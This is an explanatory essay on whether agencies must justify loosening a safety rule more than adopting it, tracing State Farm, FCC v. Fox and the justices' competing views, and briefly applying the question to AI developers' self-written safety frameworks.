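# Whether loosening a safety rule should face stricter scrutiny than adopting it

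## Two questions: whether a rule is changed, and in which direction

US federal agencies write many of the safety rules that bind companies, and they can later change or repeal them. There is an old dispute in administrative law over whether an agency must then give the public more justification than it had to give when it made the rule, less, or the same amount. The Supreme Court considered the question in 1983, in a case about airbags and automatic seatbelts, and split five to four over part of it in 2009, in a case about swearing on television. The dispute now matters outside government too, because some companies that build advanced AI systems have published commitments on how they will handle severe risks and later relaxed those commitments.

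Loosening a rule or commitment means changing it so that it requires less protection than before, and tightening it means changing it so that it requires more. Lawyers call an agency's outright repeal of its own rule a rescission.

### How an agency makes a rule and how it repeals one

Congress gives agencies their rulemaking power, and rules issued under it can bind the public with the force of a statute, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2025). Section 553 of the *Administrative Procedure Act* (1946) sets out the basic procedure. The agency publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, stating its legal authority for the rule and either the proposed terms or a description of the issues. After considering written comments from interested people, it issues the final rule with a "concise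 general statement" of its basis and purpose. *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules* (Bowers and Sheffner, 2021) notes that in practice these statements are often long, partly because courts expect the agency to answer every significant comment. The rule normally takes effect no sooner than thirty days after publication.

Repeal follows the same procedure as adoption. An agency that wants to rescind a rule must in effect issue a new rule to replace it, and Bowers and Sheffner add that courts have generally treated the suspension of a published rule in the same way. Section 553 makes loosening easier in one small respect, because a rule that "relieves a restriction" can take effect without the thirty-day wait. The agency must still give notice, take comments and state its reasons.

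Agencies can skip notice and comment when they find "good cause" to think the procedure impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. In April 2025 the White House (2025) told agency heads to use this exception, where the law allowed, to repeal regulations that were unlawful on their face, reasoning that continuing to enforce them is plainly against the public interest. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026) quotes a much narrower reading, from a federal appeals court in 1981, that agencies should use such exceptions only in emergencies. The disagreement matters for rescission in particular because, on the broad reading, an agency could repeal a rule without public comment even if it needed public comment to adopt the rule.

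Agencies also make policy without writing rules, by announcing a principle when they decide an individual case. These decisions don't go through notice and comment, but courts still review them.

### What a reviewing court looks for

The U.S. Code's *Scope of review* (2011) section requires courts to set aside agency action that they find "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law". Courts have built a test on the first two of those words, called arbitrary-and-capricious review, and use it to strike down agency decisions that lack a reasoned explanation.

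Courts usually take the test from the Supreme Court's airbag case, *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm* (1983). The agency must examine the relevant data and show a rational connection between the facts it found and the choice it made. Its decision will normally fail if it relied on factors that Congress did not mean it to consider, entirely overlooked an important aspect of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence, or reached a conclusion too implausible to be put down to a difference of view or to expertise. Suppose an agency had capped workers' exposure to a solvent because of a dozen studies of liver damage, and then lifted the cap without mentioning liver damage. A court would probably send that decision back, even if there were good reasons to lift the cap.

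But the review is narrow. Judges may not replace the agency's policy judgment with their own. They will accept an unclear explanation if they can tell how the agency reached its result, but they may not supply a reason the agency never gave. An agency that loses can reconsider the matter and may adopt the same policy with a better explanation. So the argument over changed rules is about how much an agency must explain, and all sides accept that rules can change.

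### The fleeting-expletive case

The Supreme Court's opinion in *Federal Communications Commission v. Fox Television Stations, Inc* (2009) describes the facts of the case. Federal law bans indecent language on broadcast radio and television, and Congress has told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, to enforce the ban between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m. The FCC can fine a station or take away its licence.

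The FCC first used the ban in 1975, against a daytime broadcast of a monologue in which the comedian George Carlin repeated a list of "filthy words". The Supreme Court upheld that decision in 1978, in *FCC v. Pacifica Foundation*, but left open whether the FCC could also act against an occasional expletive. The FCC was cautious for years afterwards. By 1987 it had decided to judge a literal description of sex or excretion in its context, but to treat a swear word used merely as an expletive as indecent only if the use was deliberate and repeated. Its 2001 guidance for the industry still counted a passing or one-off reference in the broadcaster's favour, and in practice a single expletive on live television was safe.

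That ended after the singer Bono used a swear word on NBC's broadcast of the Golden Globes to stress how pleased he was. The FCC's enforcement staff found the broadcast wasn't indecent, since the word was fleeting and described nothing sexual. In March 2004 the full Commission overruled its staff. It found that the word has a sexual connotation however a speaker uses it, that a blanket exemption would probably lead to more swearing, and that new technology had made it far easier to bleep out a single word. It declared that earlier rulings to the contrary were "no longer good law". Because those rulings would have allowed the broadcast, it imposed no penalty on NBC.

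At a hearing about three weeks before the order, members of a House subcommittee questioned all five commissioners about weak enforcement. Justice Scalia mentioned this pressure in a part of his opinion that only four justices supported.

The case that reached the Supreme Court concerned two Fox broadcasts from before the Golden Globes order. At the 2002 Billboard Music Awards, Cher dismissed her critics with an expletive, and at the 2003 ceremony, Nicole Richie used two swear words. About 2.5 million minors saw each broadcast. The FCC found both indecent in 2006. After an appeals court returned the matter at the FCC's request, the agency heard the broadcasters' objections and reached the same finding, again without imposing a fine or other sanction. It argued that both broadcasts would have violated even its old policy. The majority in *Fox* called that argument superfluous and, as to Cher,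 perhaps not entirely convincing.

In 2007, the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit sided with Fox and other networks and set aside the FCC's orders as inadequately reasoned, with one judge dissenting. The court relied partly on its own precedents, which require an agency that drops a policy to explain why its original reasons are no longer decisive. It doubted that the new policy was constitutional but did not decide that question.

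The Supreme Court reversed on April 28, 2009. Scalia wrote for a five-justice majority that included Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Kennedy, Thomas and Alito. Kennedy did not join the section that answered the dissenters, and he wrote separately on when a change of policy calls for a fuller explanation. Thomas wrote separately to question the older decisions that let the government regulate broadcast speech more than other speech. Justice Breyer wrote the main dissent, joined by Justices Stevens, Souter and Ginsburg. Stevens and Ginsburg also wrote their own dissents. The majority did not decide the free-speech question, so the decision concerns only whether the FCC's explanation was adequate.

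### The change question and the direction question

In *Fox*, the FCC had made its policy stricter, increasing the protection it gave to children in the audience. The majority's language covers agency change in general, and lawyers now cite the case for changes of every kind. Bowers and Sheffner base their account of how courts review rescissions largely on it. But the justices did not have to decide whether an agency that reduces a protection owes the public something extra.

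The change question is whether changing an existing rule needs more justification than adopting one for the first time. The direction question is whether loosening a rule needs more justification than tightening it. The table shows where the two cases fall.

| | Stricter | Looser |
|---|---|---|
| **First rule** | The federal car-safety standard of 1967 that required seatbelts in all new cars | An agency's first exemption from a ban that Congress wrote |
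| **Changed rule** | *Fox*: the FCC stops tolerating the single expletive (2004) | *State Farm*: the car-safety agency rescinds its requirement of airbags or automatic seatbelts (1981) |

The change question is about the difference between the top and bottom rows, and the direction question is about the difference between the left and right columns. A first rule has no predecessor, so its direction depends on whether it adds to or reduces the protection already in the law. The answers to the two questions are independent. Someone might think that every change needs a special explanation, whatever its direction, or might care only about direction.

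*State Farm* is the case about loosening, and the Court remarked in it that the direction of a change makes no difference to the standard of review. The regulation's history also shows how rare a true first rule can be. Over about sixty rulemaking notices, the government imposed the requirement for automatic protection, amended it, rescinded it, imposed it again and rescinded it again. Most disputes over established safety rules belong in the bottom row.

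The direction of a change is not always obvious either. The FCC's new policy gave children more protection and broadcasters less freedom to speak, so a broadcaster could fairly say it weakened a safeguard. The natural measure of a safety rule is how much it protects the people it is meant to protect, and by that measure the FCC tightened its policy.

### Four views

Scalia's majority opinion held that a changed rule faces the same test as a first rule. The agency must know that it is changing course and have good reasons for the new policy, but it need not prove that those reasons are better than the reasons for the old one. Breyer argued in dissent, and Kennedy partly agreed, that the agency must also explain why the reasons for the old policy no longer hold. Both tests apply equally whether the agency tightens or loosens a rule.

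The other two views depend on the direction of the change. One is that loosening a protection needs more justification than tightening it. This is the reasoning behind anti-backsliding rules, which are laws that forbid or specially restrict weakening an existing protection. The other is that loosening should be easier than tightening, because a restriction keeps imposing burdens for as long as it is in force, while removing it imposes few.

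### Commitments that a company writes for itself

All of this law concerns government agencies. The nearest thing to a safety rule at most AI developers is a safety framework, a document that sets out how the developer will test its models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) dates the practice to 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers promised to publish such frameworks, and in 2025 twelve companies published or updated one. Most of the frameworks cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that can act on their own to a dangerous degree.

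Much of their content consists of if-then commitments, under which a developer will take a stated step if tests show that a model has reached a stated level of dangerous ability. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a model that could meaningfully help novices to make and use such weapons, which would oblige the developer to add stronger security, controls on deployment and real-time monitoring. Some of the steps are drastic. In the version of OpenAI's framework that they describe, the company must halt development of a model at the "Critical" level until its safeguards meet a set standard. A developer can therefore loosen a commitment by raising the level of danger that triggers it or by weakening the step that follows.

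The developer both writes and revises this document. By the time of the report, Anthropic's framework had reached version 2.2 and Google DeepMind's version 3.0. Bengio and colleagues found few outside assessments of whether companies comply with their frameworks, and no standardised external audits. Legislators have begun to act, notably in California, where SB 53 sets transparency requirements for the frameworks. But the Administrative Procedure Act does not apply to private developers, because an "agency" under the Act is, as Bowers and Sheffner note, an authority of the United States government. A developer that revises its framework therefore owes no notice or comment period under the Act, and no court will review the revision for arbitrariness as it would review the repeal of an agency's rule.

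## The view that every change faces the same test

In *Fox* (2009), the majority held that an agency changing a rule owes the public the same kind of justification as it would for a first rule. The Court had already held in *State Farm* (1983) that loosening a rule doesn't call for stricter scrutiny than tightening one. Anyone who accepts both holdings needs only one test for first rules and for changes in either direction.

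### What an agency must show

Scalia wrote for the Supreme Court in *Fox* that an agency changing its policy must show that it knows it is doing so, which means it can't drop a policy in silence or disregard rules still on the books. The statute must permit the new policy, and the agency must have good reasons for it. The agency must also believe that the new policy is better than the old one, though Scalia thought a deliberate change was enough to show this.

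An agency that changes a rule has only one extra duty, to acknowledge the change, and it can do that in a sentence or two. It does not have to convince a court that its new reasons are better than its old ones. Suppose there are respectable arguments for capping workers' exposure to a solvent at 10 parts per million and for capping it at 20. Under Scalia's standard, the agency can move from 10 to 20, or from 20 to 10, as long as it acknowledges the change and gives its arguments for the new limit.

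Scalia left out the comparison because a court that ranked the old reasons against the new would be deciding which policy it preferred, and arbitrary-and-capricious review does not allow that. In a footnote, he wrote that earlier decisions require an agency to explain a change so that judges can follow its reasoning and check it against the statute. In his view, those decisions don't entitle judges to weigh the merits of the change themselves.

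### When the old rule still matters

Scalia accepted that an agency must sometimes explain a change more fully than it would a first rule, and he gave two examples. The first is when the new policy rests on factual findings that contradict those behind the old one. If the agency capped the solvent at 10 because it found that higher exposures damage the liver, and now raises the cap because it finds that they don't, it has to explain why it no longer accepts the earlier finding. The second is when people have seriously relied on the old policy, like a factory owner who bought expensive ventilation to meet the cap. The opinion doesn't limit this to regulated companies, so workers who took jobs at the factory because of the cap might count too.

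Scalia denied that this requirement penalizes change, although an agency making its first rule has no earlier findings to contradict. He held that the agency owes the extra explanation because ignoring such facts would be arbitrary in any decision, and that the "mere fact of policy change" adds nothing to the burden. Kennedy made a similar point in his separate opinion, writing that an agency can't disregard its own inconvenient findings any more than it can ignore inconvenient facts when it starts from nothing. On this view, an agency with earlier findings may have more to explain, but it faces the same standard as an agency without them.

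These exceptions matter a good deal for safety rules. Such rules usually rest on findings about how often something hurts people, so an agency that loosens one will often have to address its earlier findings. But sometimes it can keep those findings and change only the weight it gives them. It might still believe that exposure at 20 parts per million damages some people's livers, but now think that preventing the damage costs too much. If nobody has relied heavily on the old cap, Scalia's standard requires only good reasons for the new one. The choice between his standard and a stricter one matters most in cases like this.

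### The stricter test and the FCC's order

The Second Circuit had used a stricter test, taken from its own decision in a 1985 labour case. An agency had to explain why the original reasons for the old rule were no longer decisive, and why the new rule carried out the statute at least as well as the old one. The second explanation requires the comparison that Scalia ruled out. The D.C. Circuit had also described its review as somewhat heightened when an agency reverses course. Scalia found no basis for either approach in the Administrative Procedure Act or in the Supreme Court's decisions.

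His treatment of the FCC's order shows how much easier his standard is to meet. The FCC had openly disowned its earlier rulings, so it knew it was making a change. Scalia also found it rational to treat the word as sexual in any use and to expect more swearing under a blanket exemption. He thought the new policy fitted the FCC's general practice of judging broadcasts in context.

The Second Circuit had complained that the FCC had no evidence that a passing expletive harms children. Scalia replied that nobody could run a study that deliberately exposes some children to swearing on television and shields the others, so it was enough to know that children copy what they see. He contrasted such evidence with data an agency can readily obtain, such as the costs and benefits of airbags and automatic seatbelts.

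He was less convincing on the FCC's prediction that swearing would increase. He called the prediction a matter of logic but conceded that broadcasters had perhaps not flooded the airwaves with expletives under the old policy. He suggested they may have held back because only the FCC's staff, not the full Commission, had confirmed the policy. That may be so, but the years under the old policy were the best available evidence for testing the prediction, and his standard did not require the FCC to examine them.

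Neither situation that calls for a fuller explanation changed the result. Kennedy pointed out that the FCC had based its old policy on its reading of the 1978 *Pacifica* decision and had made no findings about broadcasters or audiences that it would have to contradict.

### The airbag rule and its repeal

*State Farm* is a harder test of this view, because the agency there loosened a safety rule and lost. A 1966 statute gave the Department of Transportation power to set safety standards for new cars, which it exercised through the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The department required seatbelts in 1967, but too few people wore them, so it turned to passive restraints, which work without any action by the occupant. The two kinds were airbags and automatic seatbelts, which stay attached to the door and go around the occupant.

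According to the Supreme Court's opinion, the department adopted a passive-restraint requirement in the early 1970s but temporarily let carmakers instead fit ordinary belts with an ignition interlock, which kept the car from starting until the occupants had buckled up. Most carmakers chose the interlock, the public hated it, and in 1974 Congress barred the department from requiring or accepting it. In 1976 Secretary of Transportation William Coleman suspended the passive-restraint requirement. He thought the technology was workable and affordable but expected the public to resist it, so he proposed a trial with up to 500,000 cars. His successor, Brock Adams, dropped the trial within months and issued a new requirement that would apply to large cars from model year 1982 and to all cars by 1984. Carmakers could choose between airbags and automatic belts. NHTSA estimated in 1977 that passive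 restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths and more than 100,000 serious injuries a year.

In 1981, under a new president, NHTSA rescinded the requirement before it took effect. The agency had changed its forecast of what carmakers would do, not its view of the technology. In 1977 it had expected airbags in 60% of new cars and automatic belts in the rest, but carmakers now planned to put automatic belts in about 99%. Occupants could easily detach most of these belts, which would then protect only people who chose to refasten them. NHTSA concluded that it could no longer predict a significant rise in belt use, and that about $1 billion was too much to spend on such an uncertain benefit. It also feared that an expensive failure would turn the public against later safety measures.

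State Farm and a trade association of insurers challenged the repeal. All nine justices found it arbitrary with respect to airbags. If detachable belts would not work, the obvious response was to stop accepting them and require airbags, which NHTSA still considered effective. The agency's statement of reasons did not discuss that option. Keller (2009), in *Depoliticizing Judicial Review of Agency Rulemaking*, compares the agency to a diner who dislikes mushrooms and so asks the cook to take the mushrooms, pepperoni and sausage off a pizza.

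The carmakers and the government offered reasons in court, such as the difficulty of fitting airbags in small cars, but the justices would not accept reasons that the agency itself had not given. NHTSA should have considered airbags, they held, because the existing rule already allowed them and the agency had found in 1977 that they saved lives at a reasonable cost. The justices did not require agencies to consider every conceivable alternative. All nine also agreed that the agency should have explained why it was giving up automatic belts that occupants could not detach.

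They split five to four over the detachable belts. NHTSA had figures on how many people wore such belts in cars already on the road:

| Car | Ignition interlock | Use of manual belts | Use of automatic belts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Rabbit, 1975–80 | Yes | 34% | 84% |
| Chevrolet Chevette, 1978–79 | Yes | 34% | 72% |
| Chevrolet Chevette, 1980 | No | 31% | 70% |

NHTSA gave these figures little weight, reasoning that interlocks had raised usage and that the buyers were not typical. The 1980 Chevettes had no interlock and still showed more than double the usage, which counts against the first reason. Even so, the majority left the matter to the agency's judgment.

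The majority objected instead that NHTSA had overlooked inertia. Someone who buckles a manual belt has to do it again on the next trip, whereas an automatic belt, once reattached, keeps working until someone detaches it. Between 20% and 50% of motorists already wore belts some of the time, and for them inertia would now favour belt use. The lower court had said that use would need to rise by 13 percentage points to justify the rule's cost, and NHTSA had said that it could not reliably predict a rise of even five. The majority thought NHTSA could not reach that conclusion without discussing occasional users. Justice Rehnquist and three others found the agency's explanation adequate. The Court sent the matter back to NHTSA for further consideration.

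### What the Court wrote about direction

The Supreme Court said that "the direction in which an agency chooses to move does not alter the standard" by which courts review its decision. All nine justices joined this part of the opinion, which rejected the carmakers' argument that courts should review the repeal of a rule as leniently as a refusal to make one. The Court acknowledged that an agency may find a deregulatory action easier to justify, because removing a regulation may not involve the spending that a new one requires.

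The passage separates the standard from the difficulty of meeting it. An agency that imposes a safety requirement has to defend the cost, while an agency that removes one can usually point to a saving but also has to explain the loss of protection. NHTSA failed to explain that loss adequately, despite a saving of about $1 billion. The Court reminded NHTSA that Congress had meant safety to be the pre-eminent consideration under the 1966 Act. Where a statute has a protective purpose like this, the same standard may be harder to meet for loosening a rule than for tightening it.

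The opinion is also even-handed about uncertainty. An agency may decline to issue a safety standard because it doubts that the standard will work, and it may revoke one because of serious doubts if the record supports them and the agency explains its decision. But the majority added that an agency should generally explain why it is repealing a rule without first looking for more evidence, which slightly favours the existing rule.

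Most of the later disagreement comes from a sentence in the unanimous part, which says that an agency rescinding a rule must supply reasoning "beyond that which may be required when an agency does not act". Breyer took this to mean that a change of policy needs a fuller explanation than a first policy. Scalia emphasized the words "when an agency does not act" and read the sentence as comparing repeal with doing nothing. An agency that has never regulated solvents may need to say very little about why, while an agency that lifts a cap on solvents must give reasons. The sentence does not compare repealing a rule with adopting one.

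Scalia's reading of those words is better, since the Court was answering the carmakers' claim that repeal resembles inaction. The surrounding lines support him less. The opinion describes a settled rule as embodying the agency's informed judgment, and adds that any presumption Congress established is against changes in current policy that the rulemaking record does not justify. Scalia traced the language about settled rules to a 1973 opinion which, he wrote, required only enough explanation for a court to understand the agency's decision. A defender of his view can also argue that the presumption adds no requirement, because it only blocks changes that the record does not justify, and a first rule would also fail without that justification.

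### Arguments for a single test

The Administrative Procedure Act gives this view its most direct support. One provision has courts compel action that an agency has unlawfully withheld, and another has them set aside arbitrary action. Scalia pointed out that the Act does not distinguish between an agency's first action and a later action that undoes or revises it. The 1966 car-safety statute was even clearer, because it applied the same review to orders "establishing, amending, or revoking" a standard.

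A single test also keeps courts from treating identical rules differently. Suppose two agencies adopt the same solvent cap today on the same evidence, but one of them is replacing an older cap. Under a stricter test for change, a court could uphold the new rule and strike down the replacement, even though workers under both would be equally safe. Experience under the older cap may well be relevant, but the ordinary test already requires the agency to address it as part of the evidence.

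If changing a rule took more justification than making one, officials who acted first would also bind those who came later, including officials elected to do something different. Keller gives the example of President George W. Bush's last months in office, when his administration hurried to finish rules loosening consumer and environmental protections. A stricter test for change would have shielded those rules once they were in force, because the Obama administration would have had to meet it to restore the protections. Extra scrutiny of all changes therefore favours whatever rule is in force, whether or not it is the safer one.

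In *Symmetry's Mandate*, Walters makes the fullest case that the direction of a change should make no difference, although his subject is how agencies interpret statutes. Borrowing terms from statistics, he says an agency makes a Type I error when it regulates more than the best reading of a statute allows, and a Type II error when it regulates less than the best reading requires. If Congress tells an agency to do two things, the agency departs from the statute equally by adding a third or by doing only one. Walters sees no neutral reason to excuse one kind of error more readily than the other unless Congress has indicated a preference. He adds that the Administrative Procedure Act defines agency action to include a failure to act.

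Walters finds that courts and critics of agency power often treat the two errors differently. For example, a statute requires the Bureau of Land Management to keep certain land suitable for preservation as wilderness. If the Bureau banned all off-road vehicles there, their owners could sue, and a court would decide whether the statute authorised the ban. But in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court declined to intervene over a complaint that the Bureau had done too little about the vehicles, because the duty was not specific enough. Walters suspects that errors of omission are more common. He cites a study by Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, who found that agencies had issued regulations under only 41% of the statutory provisions that authorised them.

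His other argument is political. Over-regulation mostly hurts the companies an agency regulates, and under-regulation mostly hurts the people the rules are meant to protect. If courts correct only one kind of error, the same side keeps losing, and Walters cites research on elections suggesting that repeated losses reduce people's trust in a system. Equal treatment also makes both sides accept the consequences of what they ask for. A company that wants judges to review new regulations strictly has to accept equally strict review when an agency does too little.

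One objection is that a court can strike down a rule more easily than it can make a reluctant agency write one. Walters replies that the difference is one of degree, because striking down a rule also disrupts an agency's plans and may force it to redo years of work. But he thinks that closely reviewing every failure to act would overwhelm the courts. He concludes that courts that treat errors of action and inaction evenly will probably end up deferring to agencies on both.

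Walters's argument supports Scalia only in part. A statute often allows an agency a range of lawful choices, and an agency that moves from one lawful rule to another makes neither of the errors Walters describes. His argument applies to such changes at most by analogy, and it has no bearing on whether change itself needs extra justification. Walters and Scalia also disagree about inaction. Scalia's reading of *State Farm* depends on treating a failure to act differently from a repeal, and he based that distinction on the separate provisions for withheld action and arbitrary action. Walters cites the same provisions as evidence that the law should treat action and inaction alike.

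A standard applied evenly may still have uneven effects. Pojanowski (2025) discusses this problem in *Symmetry's Domain*, a review of Zachary Price's book *Constitutional Symmetry*. Price argues that either deference to agencies or strict review can favour one party even if judges apply it identically to both, because deference suits people who want an energetic federal government and strict review suits people who want a smaller one. This is his reply to the thought that demanding review of agencies' reasons can obstruct President Trump as much as President Biden. The argument is about how strict the common standard should be, and it doesn't show that judges should use different standards for loosening and tightening. But it does mean that supporters of a single test can't claim political neutrality merely because they apply the same test to every change.

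### Whether *Fox* weakened *State Farm*

If the single test is very weak, agencies can loosen safety rules with little trouble. Keller argues that *Fox* made the test much weaker. He was a law clerk to Kennedy when his article appeared, but wrote in his own name. In *State Farm*, the Court had listed ways a decision can fail, such as overlooking an important aspect of the problem. Keller contends that the *Fox* majority implicitly eliminated this list, along with "hard look" review, the D.C. Circuit's practice of closely examining an agency's record and reasoning. He notes that neither Scalia nor Kennedy mentioned the list, while Breyer quoted it and would have set the FCC's order aside. He adds that Scalia asked only whether the FCC's reasons were rational, and accepted its prediction without evidence.

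The opinions give him less support than he claims. Scalia took his governing standard from *State Farm*. For the point that a court may set aside a decision because the agency failed to produce readily available data, he cited the pages of *State Farm* on the evidence about airbags and seatbelts, including pages that only five justices had joined. Kennedy, who cast the deciding vote, treated *State Farm* as good law. He relied on it for the principle that an agency can't ignore its earlier findings, but found that the FCC's case did not raise that concern. Scalia also answered the dissenters' complaint that the FCC had neglected free speech and small local broadcasters, which he would hardly have needed to do if agencies were now free to overlook important matters. He replied that the FCC had written more than 1,300 words on the first and had left room for leniency towards the second.

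The 1981 repeal would meet part of Scalia's standard, since NHTSA knew that it was changing course and believed that the change was right. But NHTSA would lose again on airbags, because it gave no reason for abandoning them even though it still thought they would save lives. The result on detachable belts is harder to predict. NHTSA gave reasons for that part of its decision, and judges who defer to an agency's forecasts as readily as Scalia did in *Fox* might well side with Rehnquist.

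Demanding review also continued after *Fox*. Sixteen years later, Pojanowski still described a strict version of *State Farm* as an obstacle for presidents of both parties, and he wrote that American courts had not adopted a regime of greater deference to agencies on policy. The *Fox* majority rejected a reading of *State Farm* that would require stronger reasons for every change of policy than for a first policy, but an agency that repeals a safety rule must still account for what it found when it made the rule.

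## The view that a change must explain why the old reasons no longer hold

Scalia's standard requires an agency to address its earlier findings of fact when a new policy contradicts them. Breyer, writing for four members of the Supreme Court in *Fox*, wanted agencies to address their earlier reasons more generally, including how they had read the law and what they had thought was good policy. He wrote that an agency that changes a rule must answer the question "Why did you change?" and can't do so just by listing the new rule's merits.

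### What Breyer asked of an agency

Breyer began by noting that the FCC's commissioners served fixed terms and did not answer directly to voters, which he thought made it more important for courts to check their reasons. He accepted that the commissioners had broad authority to choose a policy, but not for purely political reasons or because of an unexplained preference. He traced the principle to an English case of 1598, in which Sir Edward Coke held that sewer commissioners with discretionary power still had to follow reason and law. American courts have enforced a duty of reasoned decision-making for over a century, as Pierce (2026) notes in *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making*.

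Breyer thought that when an agency changes a policy, this duty includes explaining why it now rejects the considerations that led it to adopt the old one. The agency might point to changed circumstances or give another good reason for the change.

He illustrated the point with an imaginary administrator deciding which side of the road people will drive on. The administrator chooses the right and explains that one side seemed as good as the other, so he flipped a coin. That explanation is sensible because drivers need a rule and either one will do. Twenty-five years later, he moves everyone to the left and says he flipped a coin again. The explanation is now absurd, even though the left is still as good a side as the right.

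Dorf (2009), in *The Supreme Court Upholds the FCC's Policy on "Fleeting Expletives"*, argues that a policy can be reasonable as a first choice and arbitrary as a later change. He thinks the rule about which side of the road to drive on proves this, because once the rule is in place, drivers form habits and manufacturers design cars for that side.

Breyer's example of an administrator who chooses by coin flip which side of the road people drive on, then switches sides 25 years later, does prove that a change can need more explanation than the original choice. But Scalia could agree, because his standard already requires an agency to consider serious reliance on the old rule, and a whole country's driving habits would surely count. The administrator also had no earlier reasons to answer, since the first choice was a coin flip. A better test of Breyer's view would be a rule that an agency adopted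 for good reasons and that nobody has relied on much.

Breyer denied that he was asking for a heightened standard. He said he was applying the ordinary standard, which required the agency to address the relevant facts, including the fact that it had changed its mind. He did not require the agency to show that its new reasons were better than its old ones, so his test was milder than the Second Circuit's, although he would have upheld that court's judgment.

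He even accepted that an agency's explanation may sometimes be simply "We now weigh the relevant considerations differently." But if the old policy had a specific basis, such as a finding of fact, a view of the law, or a need to coordinate with another agency, he thought the agency should normally address that basis and explain why it no longer controls the decision.

Breyer objected that the majority seemed to let an agency answer "why change?" with "we prefer the new policy", even if the agency had never looked at the main reasons for the old one. If that answer is always good enough, he asked, why make the agency acknowledge the change at all? Scalia's requirement has some use, since an open acknowledgement lets people know which policy is in force and stops an agency from drifting away from its own rules. But it doesn't show whether the agency remembered why it had the old policy.

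### Two gaps in the FCC's order

Breyer found that the FCC had left out two important matters, the first of which was the Constitution. The Court had upheld the FCC in *Pacifica* by only five votes to four, and two of the five, Justices Powell and Blackmun, stressed that they were not deciding about the isolated use of an offensive word. The FCC took this as a sign of where the constitutional limit lay, and it explained in 1978, 1983 and 1987 that it tolerated single expletives to stay within *Pacifica*.

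When the FCC stopped tolerating occasional expletives, it wrote that the Court had left open in *Pacifica* whether they could be indecent. Breyer counted 28 words on this point, which the FCC had used in two orders. In those words, the FCC did not mention that it had once read *Pacifica* differently, so it did not explain why it had changed its mind.

Scalia answered for only four justices, in the part of his opinion that Kennedy did not join. He knew of no case in which the Court had reversed an agency for failing to discuss the Court's own decisions adequately. He pointed out that the FCC had devoted four pages to defending its policy under the First Amendment. *Pacifica* had also drawn no constitutional line at single expletives, so in his view the FCC had none to account for. Breyer replied that the four pages dealt with a different argument, that changes in the broadcasting industry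 had made all regulation of indecency unconstitutional.

Scalia was right about what *Pacifica* decided, but Breyer's objection concerned the FCC's own view of the case, which it had treated as a limit for decades. If the new commissioners thought their predecessors had been too cautious, they could have said so in a paragraph. Dorf sees nothing wrong with requiring this. He argues that all officials are supposed to consider the Constitution, so making agencies do it would spread the work of interpretation beyond the courts.

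Second, Breyer found that the FCC's order did not discuss how the change would affect small local broadcasters, although the FCC had long treated local coverage as a central aim of broadcast policy. The FCC had relied on bleeping being easy, but broadcasters told it that the delay equipment could cost up to $100,000 to install and run for a year, which might be more than a small station's annual profit. Fines could reach $325,000. One station manager said he had told his news staff to stop live coverage of events with crowds, except in matters of public safety or convenience.

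Scalia doubted that small stations faced much of a problem. He suggested that guests on small-town stations swear less than people in big cities, that such stations can't attract celebrities who swear, and that network programmes reach them already bleeped. He added that the FCC had promised to consider the facts of each case and had said it might be unfair to punish a station for live coverage of a public event. Breyer answered that, in the same order, the FCC had refused an outright exemption for news and had not mentioned stations that could not afford the equipment. He would have accepted either an exemption for those stations or a reason for refusing one.

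Breyer's argument is stronger than Scalia's on this point. Scalia, not the agency, made the remarks about small-town guests and network programmes, so they support his position only if they show that the matter was too minor to need discussion. That is hard to accept, because stations had told the FCC that they were cutting their coverage.

But this omission, unlike the first, has little to do with what the FCC used to think. If the agency had never had a policy on single expletives and had banned them in 2004, ignoring the small stations would have been just as serious.

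Breyer also asked what was new in the reasons the FCC did give. The FCC had always known that the words were coarse. It had long argued that broadcasts can offend children before anyone has a chance to switch them off, and anyone could have seen in 1978 that the old policy allowed stations to air expletives one at a time. Yet the FCC offered no evidence that stations had done so in 25 years under that policy. The one new fact was better bleeping technology, but the FCC had overlooked the stations that could not afford it. Breyer concluded that the FCC had really changed its policy because it liked the new one better. He thought an elected official might give that reason, but an agency making a major change could not.

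### Stevens and the agency's first view

Stevens joined Breyer's dissent but gave the old policy more weight. Congress had created the FCC as an expert body, with members chosen by a bipartisan procedure, to keep broadcasting policy away from political influence. Stevens reasoned that such a body uses power delegated by Congress when it writes rules. Courts should therefore strongly presume that its first views on a subject also reflect the views of Congress, and the agency should have to justify why its earlier policy is no longer sound. He also thought that broadcasters facing crippling fines had a substantial interest in stable rules, and he noted that the old policy had not proved unworkable.

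Scalia responded that if the FCC was an agent of Congress, pressure from Congress for stricter enforcement would seem to explain the change adequately. Stevens replied that a few subcommittee members do not speak for Congress. Scalia said he had never claimed they did, only that committees with power over an agency's budget and oversight influence what it does. He also objected to letting the "dead hand" of a departed oversight committee limit the discretion a statute gives an agency.

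The history of the indecency ban does not fit Stevens's presumption well. Congress first banned indecent radio broadcasts in 1927, the FCC first applied the ban to a broadcast in 1975, and its policy on single expletives came a few years later. Commissioners writing half a century after the statute had no special knowledge of what Congress meant. An agency's first view also does not always protect the public more. In *Fox* the presumption would have favoured the lenient policy, and an agency that began with a weak safety rule would have to overcome the same presumption to strengthen it.

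Stevens's argument has since lost much of its legal basis. He relied on *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), which allowed Congress to protect members of independent commissions from being fired by the president. The Court overruled that decision on June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, as Hickman, Pierce and Walker (2026) report in *Summer 2026 Update*, a supplement to their administrative law textbook. The ruling also weakens Breyer's opening point about commissioners' independence. His main argument still holds, because the Administrative Procedure Act also covers agencies under the president's direct control, including the car-safety agency that lost in *State Farm*.

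Experts quoted in Law360's *Volatility May Follow As Justices Make Agency Firings Easier* expect agency policies to change faster from one president to the next after the ruling. If they are right, courts will hear more disputes about what an agency must explain when it changes a policy.

### Kennedy and the two majorities

Kennedy cast the fifth vote for Scalia's standard. But in his separate opinion he agreed with Breyer that an agency reversing an earlier determination must explain why it now rejects "the considerations that led it to adopt that initial policy".

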